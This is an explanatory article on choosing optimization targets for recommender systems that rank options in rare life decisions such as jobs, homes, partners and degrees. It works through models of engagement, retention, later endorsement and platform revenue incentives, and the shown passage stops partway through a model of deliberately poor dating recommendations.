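# Recommender objectives for rare, high-stakes decisions with almost no feedback

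## Decisions made once or twice in a life, and the systems that rank the options

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or orders options for a person. Recommenders arrange the films on Netflix, the profiles on a dating app, the vacancies on a job site and the flats on a property portal. A chatbot that suggests which universities to apply to is also a recommender, even though its output is a paragraph. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, describe recommenders in general as software that helps people choose among a large number of items, usually by narrowing them to a small set.

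Engineers developed most recommendation methods for films, songs, posts and shopping, where people choose often and a bad choice does little harm. Companies and governments now use similar methods for choices people make once or twice in a life, such as a partner, a home, a degree, a job or a pension. The difficulty is deciding what these systems should optimize for.

### How a recommender produces a list

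*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence in large commercial systems. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough method then picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate, and the user sees those with the highest scores. Many systems finally compare the items with one another to avoid showing many near-identical ones.

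A recommender gives each option a numerical score and sorts the options by it. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) writes the score as a function $f(u, i, R)$, where $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item and $R$ is the record of what users have done with items so far (ratings, clicks, purchases). Job recommenders also use a score. According to *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), which uses field experiments to design such systems, all of them compute a matching score $S_{i,j}$ for job seeker $i$ and vacancy $j$, and the simplest way to make $k$ recommendations is to show the $k$ vacancies that score highest.

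The meaning of a high number depends on the objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune the recommender to maximize. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) traces how the usual objective changed. In the field's first decade, the task was to predict people's judgments, and the Netflix Prize, a public contest, rewarded whoever predicted viewers' ratings with the smallest root-mean-square error. With the mobile web, developers moved from ratings to signals that users give off unintentionally, such as clicks, scrolling, purchases and time spent on an item.

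These signals are commonly called engagement, meaning recorded use of a service, including messages and return visits. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly as behaviour that arises during normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. They acknowledge that this correlation is an assumption. The score is often a weighted sum of the predicted chances of several responses, plus other signals such as the credibility of a source.

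Suppose a property portal predicts that a user will click on flat A with probability 0.30 and write to its agent with probability 0.02. For flat B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. If a message counts five times as much as a click, A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40 and B scores 0.35, so A ranks first. If a message counts ten times as much, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.60, so B ranks first. The order depends on a weight that someone at the company chose, and neither score includes anything about what it would be like to live in the flat.

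Engagement became the usual objective mostly because it is convenient. Vendrov and Nixon point out that companies optimise for numbers that are easy to measure and improve. Clicks take almost no effort to collect, come from every user, including those who would never fill in a survey, and arrive within seconds, so a team can quickly compare two versions of a ranking. For films, engagement is also a tolerable proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Someone who watches to the end and returns the next evening probably liked the film, and if she didn't, she has lost only two hours.

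### Which decisions count as rare

A rare decision is a high-stakes choice that a person makes once or a few times in life, with results that become clear only after months or years. Little research has examined which decisions people themselves regard as big. The fullest study, *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023), defines a big decision as an explicit choice between two or more options by someone who knows that the outcome will have significant and often long-term consequences for how they or others live.

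Camilleri first asked 62 people to describe what makes a decision big and to give examples. Their answers contained ten characteristics of big decisions: they are rare, costly, uncertain in outcome and hard to undo, take a lot of thought, touch on a person's values, rule out other options, last a long time, and affect several areas of life and several people. The examples fell into 58 types, from quitting a job to putting down a pet. In the main study, 658 people in the United States, aged 20 to 79, each described the ten biggest decisions of their past. The five most common types were starting a new job, getting married, pursuing a degree, having a child and buying a home. Of the people who listed getting married, 48% ranked it first or second.

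Four of those five have an industry that ranks the options. Respondents rated taking social security, the US state pension, among the less important decisions, and finances had the lowest average importance of any category, at 6.70 on a scale where 1 is the biggest decision and 10 the smallest (relationships averaged 4.59). Yet a pension choice fits the definition of a rare decision about as well as any. People do not always recognize how important a decision is when they make it, so an operator who waits for users to treat a choice as important will miss some of the cases that matter.

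Of these decisions, choosing a job is the least clear example of one made only once or twice in a life. People in their seventies included an average of 2.6 career decisions among the ten decisions they each listed. A person can also leave a bad job within months, so someone on a fourth employer has learned something about employers. Even so, major decisions tend to be years apart. Respondents' average ages were 24 for pursuing a degree, 28 for getting married, 34 for buying a home and 59 for retiring. Every age group recalled more decisions from their twenties, when people have the least experience to go on, than from any other decade.

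Looking back, people rated 61.6% of the decisions very good and another 14.3% slightly good. Camilleri acknowledges that these ratings may be biased, because people tend to remember the past kindly and to judge a decision by how it turned out. A differently worded question can also produce less favorable answers. Camilleri's respondents gave education decisions an average of 4.07 out of 5, but Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, cite a 2017 Gallup survey in which most US adults would have changed their educational choices if they could. These results are compatible, because a graduate may be glad of the degree and still wish she had studied something else, and a recommender of degrees mostly influences the choice of subject and place.

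### How they differ from choosing a film

Someone who watches two films a week chooses about a hundred a year and comes to know her own taste. Besbes and colleagues note that a student choosing a university has never attended any of the candidates. She cannot learn by repetition, and may not yet have the preferences that a recommender is meant to infer. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues separate preferences that users can state in advance ("under $500, nonstop") from those that people construct as they look at options, reflect and live with the results. *How people make life's biggest decisions*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of a paper in *American Psychologist*, says that such decisions can lead to experiences and feelings that are hard or impossible to predict.

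The recommender also has little data on each person. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) notes that people do not stay long on dating and job services, which worsens the "cold start" problem, the difficulty of recommending to someone with no history. But users of these services are generally willing to fill in a detailed profile, because it improves their chances.

Feedback on these decisions also comes late. A film service can log the minute when a viewer turns off a film they dislike, but the result of choosing a degree shows years later, in a career that the recommender's maker usually can't observe. *From Score-Driven to Value-Sharing* (2024) studied Chinese families who used AI tools to apply to college. The tools were good at working out which colleges a student could get into from past admissions data and the student's score in the *gaokao* (the national entrance exam).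 Twenty-one participants marked career development as a crucial factor in their final decision, but the families found the tools inadequate on that subject. One likely reason is that admissions data come out every year in tidy form, while nobody collects data on careers and sends it back to the developer. Even people who do learn how their decision turned out learn only about the option they took.

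Finally, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues contrast services to which satisfied users return with dating and job search, where users leave after a successful recommendation. They note that losing satisfied users gives the platform's owner conflicting incentives. Return visits also mean something different, since a film subscriber who returns the next evening was probably satisfied, while a dating app user who returns after six weeks away may be there because the match failed.

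Scarcity does not distinguish life decisions from other choices, although it is sometimes cited as a further difference. Only one household can get a particular house, unlike a film that any number of people can stream, and this matters a great deal for ranking. But a holiday rental is just as scarce as a house, and few people would call booking one a life decision.

### Do people need help with them?

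In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein claim that people most need nudges for decisions that are difficult and rare, that give no prompt feedback, and whose terms are hard to translate into something they understand. A nudge is any feature of the way options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. The order of a list is one example. People get good at buying milk because they do it every week and notice when they run out, but most students choose a college only once. In general, people get fewer chances to practise when the stakes are higher. Practice also doesn't help without feedback, so a golfer who never sees where the ball stops could putt all day and get no better.

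This mechanism is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. One objection, from the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, is that Thaler and Sunstein cite no research on difficult and rare decisions at this point. Their examples of poor choosing come from easy, everyday decisions, such as eating soup or picking food in a cafeteria, and people may pay closer attention when the stakes are high. Camilleri's data give the objection some support. Heavy deliberation is one of the ten elements of a big decision, and respondents rated their decisions somewhat better when they had analysed more (a correlation of 0.17), thought for longer (0.12) or taken more advice (0.10). These correlations are small and based on people's memories of their own conduct, so they are weak evidence. Laboratory work will not easily provide better evidence,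 since Shahar Hechtlinger of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and her colleagues consider the usual simplified tasks too crude for understanding such decisions.

Paying close attention to a decision also cannot give people facts they have never had a chance to observe. Someone may think about a house for a year and still not know how people who bought a similar one felt five years later. A recommender might be able to reduce that kind of ignorance, so it could help even careful, rational people.

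### One decision per user, millions per operator

The operator of a large service sees millions of users make a decision that each of them makes only once, so it could learn things that no single user can. Vendrov and Nixon write that recommenders hold the largest datasets of real human decisions anywhere.

Some invented numbers show how large the advantage is. Suppose that 70% of people who buy a smaller home near their work are satisfied five years later, against 60% of those who buy a larger one far away. A buyer sees one outcome, her own, which tells her next to nothing about the difference. An operator that knows the outcomes of 1,000 buyers of each kind would measure the gap of 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.1 points, so chance could hardly explain it. (The two groups may differ in other ways, and the operator would have to allow for that before advising anyone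 to move closer to work.)

How much of this carries over to the next user depends on how alike people are. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, an option's value to a person is $(1-\rho)$ times its common quality plus $\rho$ times its fit with that person, where $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1. Anyone's experience of a university is evidence of its common quality, but only the experience of similar students helps much in judging fit. If $\rho$ is close to 0, a published league table would do nearly as well as a recommender. The operator's millions of cases become valuable when $\rho$ is high, if it also knows enough about each user to tell who resembles whom.

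The operator also has to know the outcomes, which is harder because by default it records only decisions. A dating app has the messages two people send until they exchange phone numbers. A job site has the application, and perhaps the hire. If the property operator in the example had to ask its buyers and only 5% replied, it would have 50 answers of each kind, the standard error would rise to about 9.5 points, and the 10-point gap would be indistinguishable from noise. Millions of recorded clicks would not help, because they don't show how the buyer felt in year five.

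An operator that knew the outcomes might still not use them for the user's benefit. In an example from Thaler and Sunstein, a phone costs $200 and has a 1% chance of breaking in its second year, so cover for that year is worth about $2 to the buyer, but the shop sells it for $20. A seller with thousands of past customers can know the failure rate, while the buyer has only one phone to judge by. They argue that competition does not remove the product, because no firm makes money by persuading people not to buy it. The operator of a recommender for homes or partners may be in the same position as the shop, depending on what it is paid for.

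## Choosing what to optimise, and where engagement goes wrong

Suppose the operator of a property portal, however it earns its money, wants its users to end up in homes that suit them. Its engineers still have to give the ranking software a number to maximize, and the portal's records don't measure how well a person's life goes after a move. There are six realistic candidates for that number.

| Target | What it records | When it arrives | How it fails for a rare decision |
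|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Which options caught someone's eye | Within seconds | People look at homes they would never buy |
| Return visits | Whether the user came back | Days or weeks | Users also come back because they have found nothing |
| Matches or applications | A step towards an option, sometimes by both parties | Days or weeks | Steps that lead nowhere count in full |
| Satisfaction on the spot | How the user feels about a list or a session | Minutes | The user has not yet lived with any of the options |
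| Endorsement on later reflection | Whether the person would choose the same again | Months or years | Few people answer, and the decision may have changed what they value |
| Life outcome | Earnings, graduation, whether a couple is still together | Years | Data are slow and patchy, and someone has to decide which outcome counts |

Further down the table, the data generally get scarcer and closer to welfare, meaning how well the person's life goes as a result of the decision.

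A match or an application is better evidence than a click because it takes the user some effort. In a two-sided market, where both parties must accept, a match also shows that the other party was willing. But a simple total treats all matches alike. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), which reports an online experiment on the job-matching service Wantedly Visit, argues that one more match does little to keep a user who already has plenty, while a user with very few may benefit much more. Counting applications also gives a hopeless one as much weight as a promising one, and the hopeless one takes the applicant just as long to write. An expected-surplus index corrects for this by combining an option's value to the person with the chance of getting it and the effort of trying.

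Asking users how satisfied they are brings in their own judgement. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give a reason to trust ratings more than choices. In their model, each item has an enrichment $u$, its real value to the user, and a temptation $v$, its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest $\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)v$ and afterwards rates it by $\lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)v$. They assume that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$ because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. The assumption is reasonable for films, which viewers rate after watching. A user who rates a shortlist of flats hasn't lived in any of them, so her rating is a forecast. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's advice has the same weakness.

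It is hard to say which life outcome a recommender should maximise. A degree recommender that maximised earnings at thirty would steer aspiring nurses towards finance. A dating recommender that maximised the number of couples still together after ten years would count some who would be happier apart as successes. The operator also has to trace people who left its service long ago, so many outcomes will be missing (a problem known as censoring). Surrogates, early measurements that predict a late outcome, can shorten the wait, but the operator still has to choose which outcome matters. Life outcomes probably work better as a check than as an objective. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dropping out of university or defaulting on a mortgage, so an operator can reject a ranker that makes these more common without first deciding what a good life is.

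### The inversion problem

An operator that maximizes clicks, returns or applications relies on behaviour to reveal preference. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) applies its title to any task whose real goal is a mental state that behavioural data do not record. The error is to treat predicted behaviour as knowledge of what people want.

They illustrate it with an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only small bags. The pantry's software correctly predicts that he will eat whatever is in front of him, so it orders larger bags, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to.

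A larger record of clicks improves the prediction of the next click, but inferring preferences from those clicks requires a theory of why people click. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behavioural data to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. Converting that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity.

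The error is more serious when people put less thought into the behaviour. An audit of Facebook found that its Feed ranked posts by friends from another ethnic group lower, even though users told researchers they valued those posts equally. The auditors did not find the same pattern in People You May Know, a feature that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately. That is encouraging for rare decisions, which people deliberate over a great deal. But most of the records come from earlier in the search, when people deliberate less. Someone who buys one house after six months of thought may have swiped past two thousand others, and the software learns mainly from the swipes.

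Rare decisions have a second gap, between what people want and what will suit them, so a recommender that predicts preferences perfectly can still recommend the wrong option. A first-time house buyer may want a large garden, say so after long reflection, and discover in her second summer that she hates gardening.

### Temptation explains only part of the harm

The best-known account of how engagement harms users compares it to snacking. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2"), and only the reflective side's interests count as welfare. The user consumes items one after another. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the reflective side is still interested, and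 uses up time worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still has something to gain from continuing with probability $q$. With probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", the item appeals to the impulsive side and the user continues regardless.

If the user visits at all, the expected length of a session $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

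The first term in each formula covers the time when the user benefits from the session, and the second covers the time when she is merely hooked. Suppose $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. With no temptation ($p = 0$), she consumes 2 items and gains 4. At $p = 0.5$ she consumes 3 items and gains 3. At $p = 0.8$ she consumes 6 items, three times as many as with no temptation, and gains nothing. If $p$ rises any further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness ($p$) varies, engagement always peaks where the user's benefit has fallen to zero.

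Some of this carries over, since some people who browse houses or dating profiles wish they didn't. But in the model the harm is wasted time, and an hour wasted on a property portal is trivial compared with thirty years of mortgage payments on the wrong house. Users in the model can also accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, so they stay away when the platform becomes bad for them. Someone looking for her first home has no such estimate.

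A less famous result in the same paper fits rare decisions better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the engagement-maximizing content must be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case doesn't require temptation. Raghavan (2022), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. One clear video solves the problem in minutes, while a series of confusing ones keeps the person watching for much longer and leaves them worse off. A platform that measures engagement would count the longer viewing as an improvement.

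The formulas show how easily this happens. If $p = 0$, nobody is hooked. With $W = 1$, a list that gets the user to a good option at once might have $\bar v = 6$ and $q = 0$, which gives 1 item and a benefit of 5. A list that makes her search longer might have $\bar v = 1.8$ and $q = 0.8$, which gives 5 items and a benefit of 4. Engagement is five times higher on the second list, although it benefits her less. Each further look is sensible because she still needs somewhere to live, so her longer search is not a failure of willpower.

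The usual remedies for overuse therefore miss this kind of harm. A reminder to take a break helps a user who stays on the site only on impulse, but someone with good reason to keep searching will dismiss it. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much unwanted time they spend on a platform. In their model, unwanted time is $p/(1-p)$, which is zero for both of the lists above, so an operator that tracked it would not detect that one is worse.

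### When a return visit is bad news

If time spent is misleading, return visits look like an improvement, since deciding to come back next week takes more thought than scrolling to the next post. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on this idea. They model a user's visits as a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. At time $t$ the rate of visits is

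$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a base rate and the sum runs over the user's past visits $t'$. Each visit gives the rate two pushes. The push from impulse has strength $\alpha_1$ and fades quickly, while the push from real usefulness has strength $\alpha_2$ and fades slowly ($\beta_2$ is smaller than $\beta_1$). Both strengths depend on the items in that visit. From the timing of returns, software can estimate which items produce the slow push and then rank by that alone.

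Agarwal and colleagues prove that the effects of impulse and usefulness can be told apart under certain conditions, and they tested their method on simulated users. It recovered the users' true preferences and reached the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement lost almost half of that utility when impulse and usefulness diverged even slightly. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user, whereas someone looking for a flat may visit only thirty times in all. A service for rare decisions would therefore have to pool users who behave alike, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

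Even with pooling, the method can get the sign of a visit's value wrong, because it treats a lasting rise in visits as evidence that the user got something of value. A flat-hunter who finds the right flat on her twelfth visit never comes back, so that visit looks nearly worthless, while the eleven before it look useful because she returned after each one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that users may keep returning even though their long-term goals are not being met, but they expect the method to point in the right direction on average, citing evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together. That is plausible for a news feed, which a reader can use for decades, but after a completed search there is no next visit to predict.

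Retention can mislead an operator comparing two rankers. Suppose each serves 1,000 users for a month. With ranker A, 200 users leave because they have found a match and 100 leave disappointed. With ranker B, 100 leave matched and 120 leave disappointed. Ranker A is better on both counts, but an operator who compares retention would choose B, because it kept 78% of its users and A kept 70%.

The gap widens if the same shares of the remaining users leave every month. Of the original 1,000, ranker A eventually matches 667 and disappoints 333, while ranker B matches 455 and disappoints 545. The average user stays 3.3 months with A and 4.5 months with B.

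Researchers are nevertheless proposing retention as an objective for these markets. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) presents a ranking method that maximises retention on both sides of a dating platform, and notes that retention corresponds directly to profit under a subscription model. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* tests a milder version, in which the recommender favours the candidates whom an extra match is most likely to keep on the service.

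The case for retention is better than the example of rankers A and B suggests. When a service maximizes the total number of matches, popular users collect most of them, and people who get none give up. A retention target moves matches towards those people, which is usually good for them. Suppose a ranker C produces the same 200 matched departures as A but only 50 disappointed ones. It keeps 750 users and correctly ranks above A. Retention orders rankers correctly when they produce the same number of successful departures, and goes wrong when they don't. An operator can find out whether these numbers differ by asking people why they are leaving. The answers will be incomplete, but even a rough count of successful departures lets the operator stop scoring them as losses.

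### Mixed lists when there is only one chance

Engagement can mislead even when users feel no temptation and their return visits reflect the value they get. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model that has two kinds of item. A popular item has the same value for everyone, set to 1 in the main example. A niche item is worth $(1-p)/p$ to a small share $p$ of users and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. (This $p$ is unrelated to moreishness.) The platform recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Taking neither is worth 0.

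Each option's value also has a random part, for the circumstances of the moment, and the user takes whichever option comes out highest. If the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, the assumption behind the standard logit model of choice, then for two items worth $V_1$ and $V_2$

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right).$$

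Engagement here is the probability that the user takes either item, and utility is the expected value of the best option available.

A list of two popular items gives an engagement of $2e/(1+2e) = 0.845$ and a utility of $\ln(1+2e) = 1.862$. If a niche item replaces one of them and $p$, the share of users who love it, is very small, the niche item is worth −1 to almost everyone. Engagement then falls to $(e+e^{-1})/(1+e+e^{-1}) = 0.755$, a loss of 10.6%, and utility for the users who don't love the item falls to $\ln(1+e+e^{-1}) = 1.408$. The few who love it get a utility of about $(1-p)/p$ each, which adds $p \times (1-p)/p$, or nearly 1, to the average. Average utility is therefore 2.408, which is 29.3% higher than with the popular list.

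The mixed list leaves almost every user about 24% worse off, and the whole average gain comes from a tiny group. If $p$ is 1%, each member of that group values the niche item at 99, on a scale where the popular item is worth 1. If they valued it at 40 instead, the mixed list would do worse on average than the popular one. The average gain would also disappear, by the same formulas, if fewer than about 45% of the group recognized the item when they saw it.

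When a platform serves the same user repeatedly, experiments of this kind lose almost no engagement. Besbes and colleagues examine a policy that shows the mixed list until a user passes over the niche item, then switches to popular items only. A user who dislikes the niche item takes it only 9% of the time, so the policy usually switches after one round. For a very patient platform (discount factor 0.999), the policy lowers engagement by 0.011% and raises utility by 53.7%. The engagement loss comes in the first round or so, and users who love niche items benefit in every later round.

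The one-round figures are only an analogy for a one-off decision. In the paper, one round means that the platform gives no weight to the future, and its users choose content whose value they can judge on sight, which a student choosing a degree can't do. Still, the analogy suggests that an operator in a market for rare decisions bears the full loss from offering variety and has no later rounds in which to recover it. The operator has to learn about unusual tastes in some other way, such as asking people before it ranks anything, or studying what happened to similar people.

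### Asking people once they know how it went

Endorsement on later reflection avoids several of these faults, because the person has seen the consequences and judges them for herself. Until recently there was little evidence on how people later judge major decisions, because researchers cannot assign people to choices such as leaving a spouse. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, got around this by inviting people who were struggling with a decision to let a coin toss settle it.

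Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, opened a website in January 2013 where visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job or break up with their partner, and flipped a virtual coin. Heads generally meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on quitting a job and 1,686 on breaking up. Levitt surveyed participants after two months and after six, and also surveyed a friend or relative if the participant had named one.

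A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. On important questions, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to report making a change than people who got tails. Because chance decided who got heads, any difference in happiness between the two groups should come from the changes that the coin caused. Levitt divides that difference by the difference in the share who made a change, which gives the effect on people who were swayed by the coin. On important questions, the estimated gain at six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale (standard error 0.65). At two months it was 0.55, too small to distinguish from zero.

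The figure of 2.15 calls for caution. It implies that the heads group as a whole was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, and the method attributes all of that difference to the 11% whose behaviour changed. If the coin affected happiness in some other way, the calculation would magnify the error about ninefold. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe, and its standard error is 2.3.

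Attrition was heavy as well. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 participants were due to receive the second survey. People who had followed the coin toss were more likely to reply, and Levitt calculates that this could account for 25–30% of the toss's apparent effect on behaviour at six months. The most serious bias would arise if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails were more likely to reply than others. Levitt checked for this using the friends' reports and found no sign of it on important questions. The participants were mostly young, male, highly educated followers of *Freakonomics*, the book and podcast series that Levitt co-created, and all of them were undecided enough to use a coin toss.

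If the main result is right, people who are undecided about a major change tend to be too cautious, and a recommender trained on their past behaviour would learn that caution. This is the inversion problem again, but in a setting where nobody is acting on impulse.

To measure endorsement, Levitt also asked participants at two months whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would decide the same way again. Those whom the coin had pushed into a change were much more likely to say yes to both, even on minor questions such as whether to go on a diet, where changing had no measurable effect on happiness. Across all participants, happiness and believing that the decision was correct had a correlation of only 0.18. The two endorsement questions had a correlation of only 0.28 with each other, so an operator that targets endorsement will get noticeably different answers depending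 on how it words the question.

Levitt excluded choices between two new options, such as two colleges or two houses, from the happiness analysis. The options differ from person to person, so there is no common "change" whose effect he could average. But these are the choices that a recommender ranks, and the study provides very little evidence about them, although it does provide evidence about whether to move at all.

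### Decisions that change what people value

The philosophical objection to this target is that some decisions change the person who later judges them. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He finally had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He applied different standards before and after, and Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a neutral standpoint for deciding which judgment was right.

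L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that the experience may also change what they care about. They therefore cannot choose as decision theory recommends, by imagining each outcome and assigning it a value. Such changes in values also matter for a recommender that maximizes later endorsement. If 95% of people who enter a monastery endorse the choice ten years later, compared with 75% of those who become accountants, the system would lean towards monasteries. A randomized trial could remove the part of this difference that comes from who enters monasteries, but not any part that comes from monastic life changing people's values.

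The objection is weaker for decisions that are unlikely to change who someone is, such as choosing between two pension funds or two flats in the same town. For these, the only problems with later endorsement are the ordinary ones of memory and missing replies. The objection is strongest for parenthood, religious vocation and perhaps marriage. A degree is somewhere in between, because universities are partly meant to shape what students care about.

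The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended a broader reply, that not knowing one's future values is another kind of uncertainty and that other people's experience is evidence about it. Someone who has never been a parent can still learn how people like her felt before and after having children, and give each possibility a probability. Paul answers that deciding this way leaves to statistics a choice that ought to express her own point of view. A recommender supplies such statistics, so the disagreement bears on how much weight its advice should carry, but it gives no reason to withhold the information from someone who wants it.

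A choice can change a person's values, so the operator must also decide which values to judge it by. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of how well an option does by the person's past, present and future values. Suppose option X scores 5 out of 10 by a user's present values and 9 by the values it would give her, while option Y scores 7 by both. With equal weights, they tie at 7. If her present values get a weight of 60%, X falls to 6.6 and Y wins. No amount of outcome data can determine that weight, and an operator that surveys users only afterwards implicitly gives all the weight to their later values. It could instead record what users say they care about before they decide, then later ask them whether they endorse the choice and how well it turned out by their original standards. Where the two answers disagree, it could show both to the next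 user.

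## Who earns when the search goes on, and what changes that

An operator that has chosen a good target, such as what users endorse years later, still needs revenue. If it earns more from people who search for longer, improving the ranking costs it money. Anyone who sets its objective or judges its results therefore needs to know who pays the operator, for what, and when.

Suppose one user finds a suitable match after three months, and another, who sees a worse ranking, finds one after six. At invented prices, the operator earns the following from each.

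| Arrangement | Who pays, and for what | Three-month search | Six-month search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The searcher, $20 a month while searching | $60 | $120 |
| Advertising | Advertisers, $3 a month for the searcher's attention | $9 | $18 |
| Pay per click | Employers, 50 cents for each of 30 clicks a month | $45 | $90 |
| Pay per hire | The employer, $900 when someone starts work | $900 | $900, three months later |
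| Upfront fee | The searcher, $100 on joining | $100 | $100 |
| Public funding | A government, through a fixed budget | No change | No change, but higher costs |

Subscriptions, advertising and clicks all bring in twice as much from the user with the worse ranking.

Job boards and dating services both ideally leave users with no need to come back, but they usually differ in who pays. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes building the recommendation page of a job site about twelve years earlier. A simple algorithm found people who had looked at the same vacancies as the user and recommended other vacancies they had looked at. Griffith attributes its success to the business model. Employers paid to post vacancies and wanted well-matched staff who would stay, and the site wanted those employers to post again. On a dating service the searcher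 pays, and only while single, so Griffith expects the same algorithm would have produced worse results there.

This is one engineer's recollection, and its evidence of success is traffic, not how long people stayed in their jobs. The search page earned money and the recommendation page didn't, so the company lost thousands of dollars a day when many people switched from search to recommendations. A company can want good matches overall and still lose money on the page that produces them. How employers pay also matters, since an employer who pays per click pays more when the search drags on.

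### Why better predictions can lower profit

Economists have modelled these incentives in detail, mostly for dating. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a dating platform with no competitors. People's tastes are points on a circle, and the closer two people are, the better they suit each other. The platform knows only whether two people are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces only pairs that are. The first search is free. A couple then leaves the platform and gradually learns how good the match is. If it turns out worse than they will tolerate, they separate, and each can pay a fee to search again.

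Let $\gamma$ be the share of matches that last. A user has on average $1/\gamma - 1$ failed matches before a lasting one, so with a fee of $\phi$ the platform's expected income per user is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right)\phi.$$

A fee of $30 brings in $90 per user if a quarter of matches last, and $30 if half of them do.

Antler and colleagues then consider two improvements to the platform's technology. If people meet candidates faster, returning to the platform becomes more attractive, so couples become choosier, fewer matches last, and profit rises. Better predictions of fit also make returning more attractive, but they give people more suitable current partners too. Antler and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger, so more matches last and profit falls.

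Solving their equations for one invented case gives an idea of the size. Let a perfect partner be worth 1 a year and the worst partner that the platform introduces 0.2 a year, with a fee of 0.5. Users meet candidates at a rate of two a year and discount the future at 5% a year, and a couple's uncertainty about their fit shrinks by 63% a year. About 34% of matches then last, and the average user pays to return 1.9 times. If users meet candidates twice as fast, 31% of matches last and income per user rises by about 17%. If the platform instead learns to screen out the worse half of partners, so that the worst is worth 0.6 a year, 48% of matches last and income per user falls by about 45%. (These figures hold the fee constant. The directions stay the same if the platform resets it.)

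Faster search and better predictions of fit both make users better off, but the platform benefits only from faster search. It therefore has no reason to invest in better predictions, or even to use all the information it already has. Returning users are not always a bad sign in this model, though. When search gets faster, people return more often because they can be choosier.

Much of the result depends on the first search being free. Better predictions make joining more valuable, and a platform that could charge newcomers for that value would have a reason to improve its predictions. Advertising could also weaken the incentive to make search faster. If the platform earns $A$ per unit of time from each searching user and users meet candidates at rate $\mu$, each round of search brings in $A/\mu$ from advertising, which shrinks as search gets faster. Antler and colleagues show that their results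 still hold when $A$ is small. They also argue that the results apply to job platforms, which would mean that Griffith's employer has a more favorable business model than most.

### Worse recommendations on purpose

In that model, the platform only chooses not to improve. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) studies a platform that already knows everything relevant about its users, and shows that such a platform may use this knowledge to recommend people who will reject each other.

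Here everyone agrees on who is desirable. Each user has a type $\theta$, and a match between types $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ is worth $\theta_i\theta_j$ to each partner. In each round the platform recommends one partner to each user and collects $s$ from each user, as a fee or through advertising. If both partners accept, they match. Otherwise both keep searching. A small share $\delta$ of users leaves each round for unrelated reasons, such as meeting someone offline.

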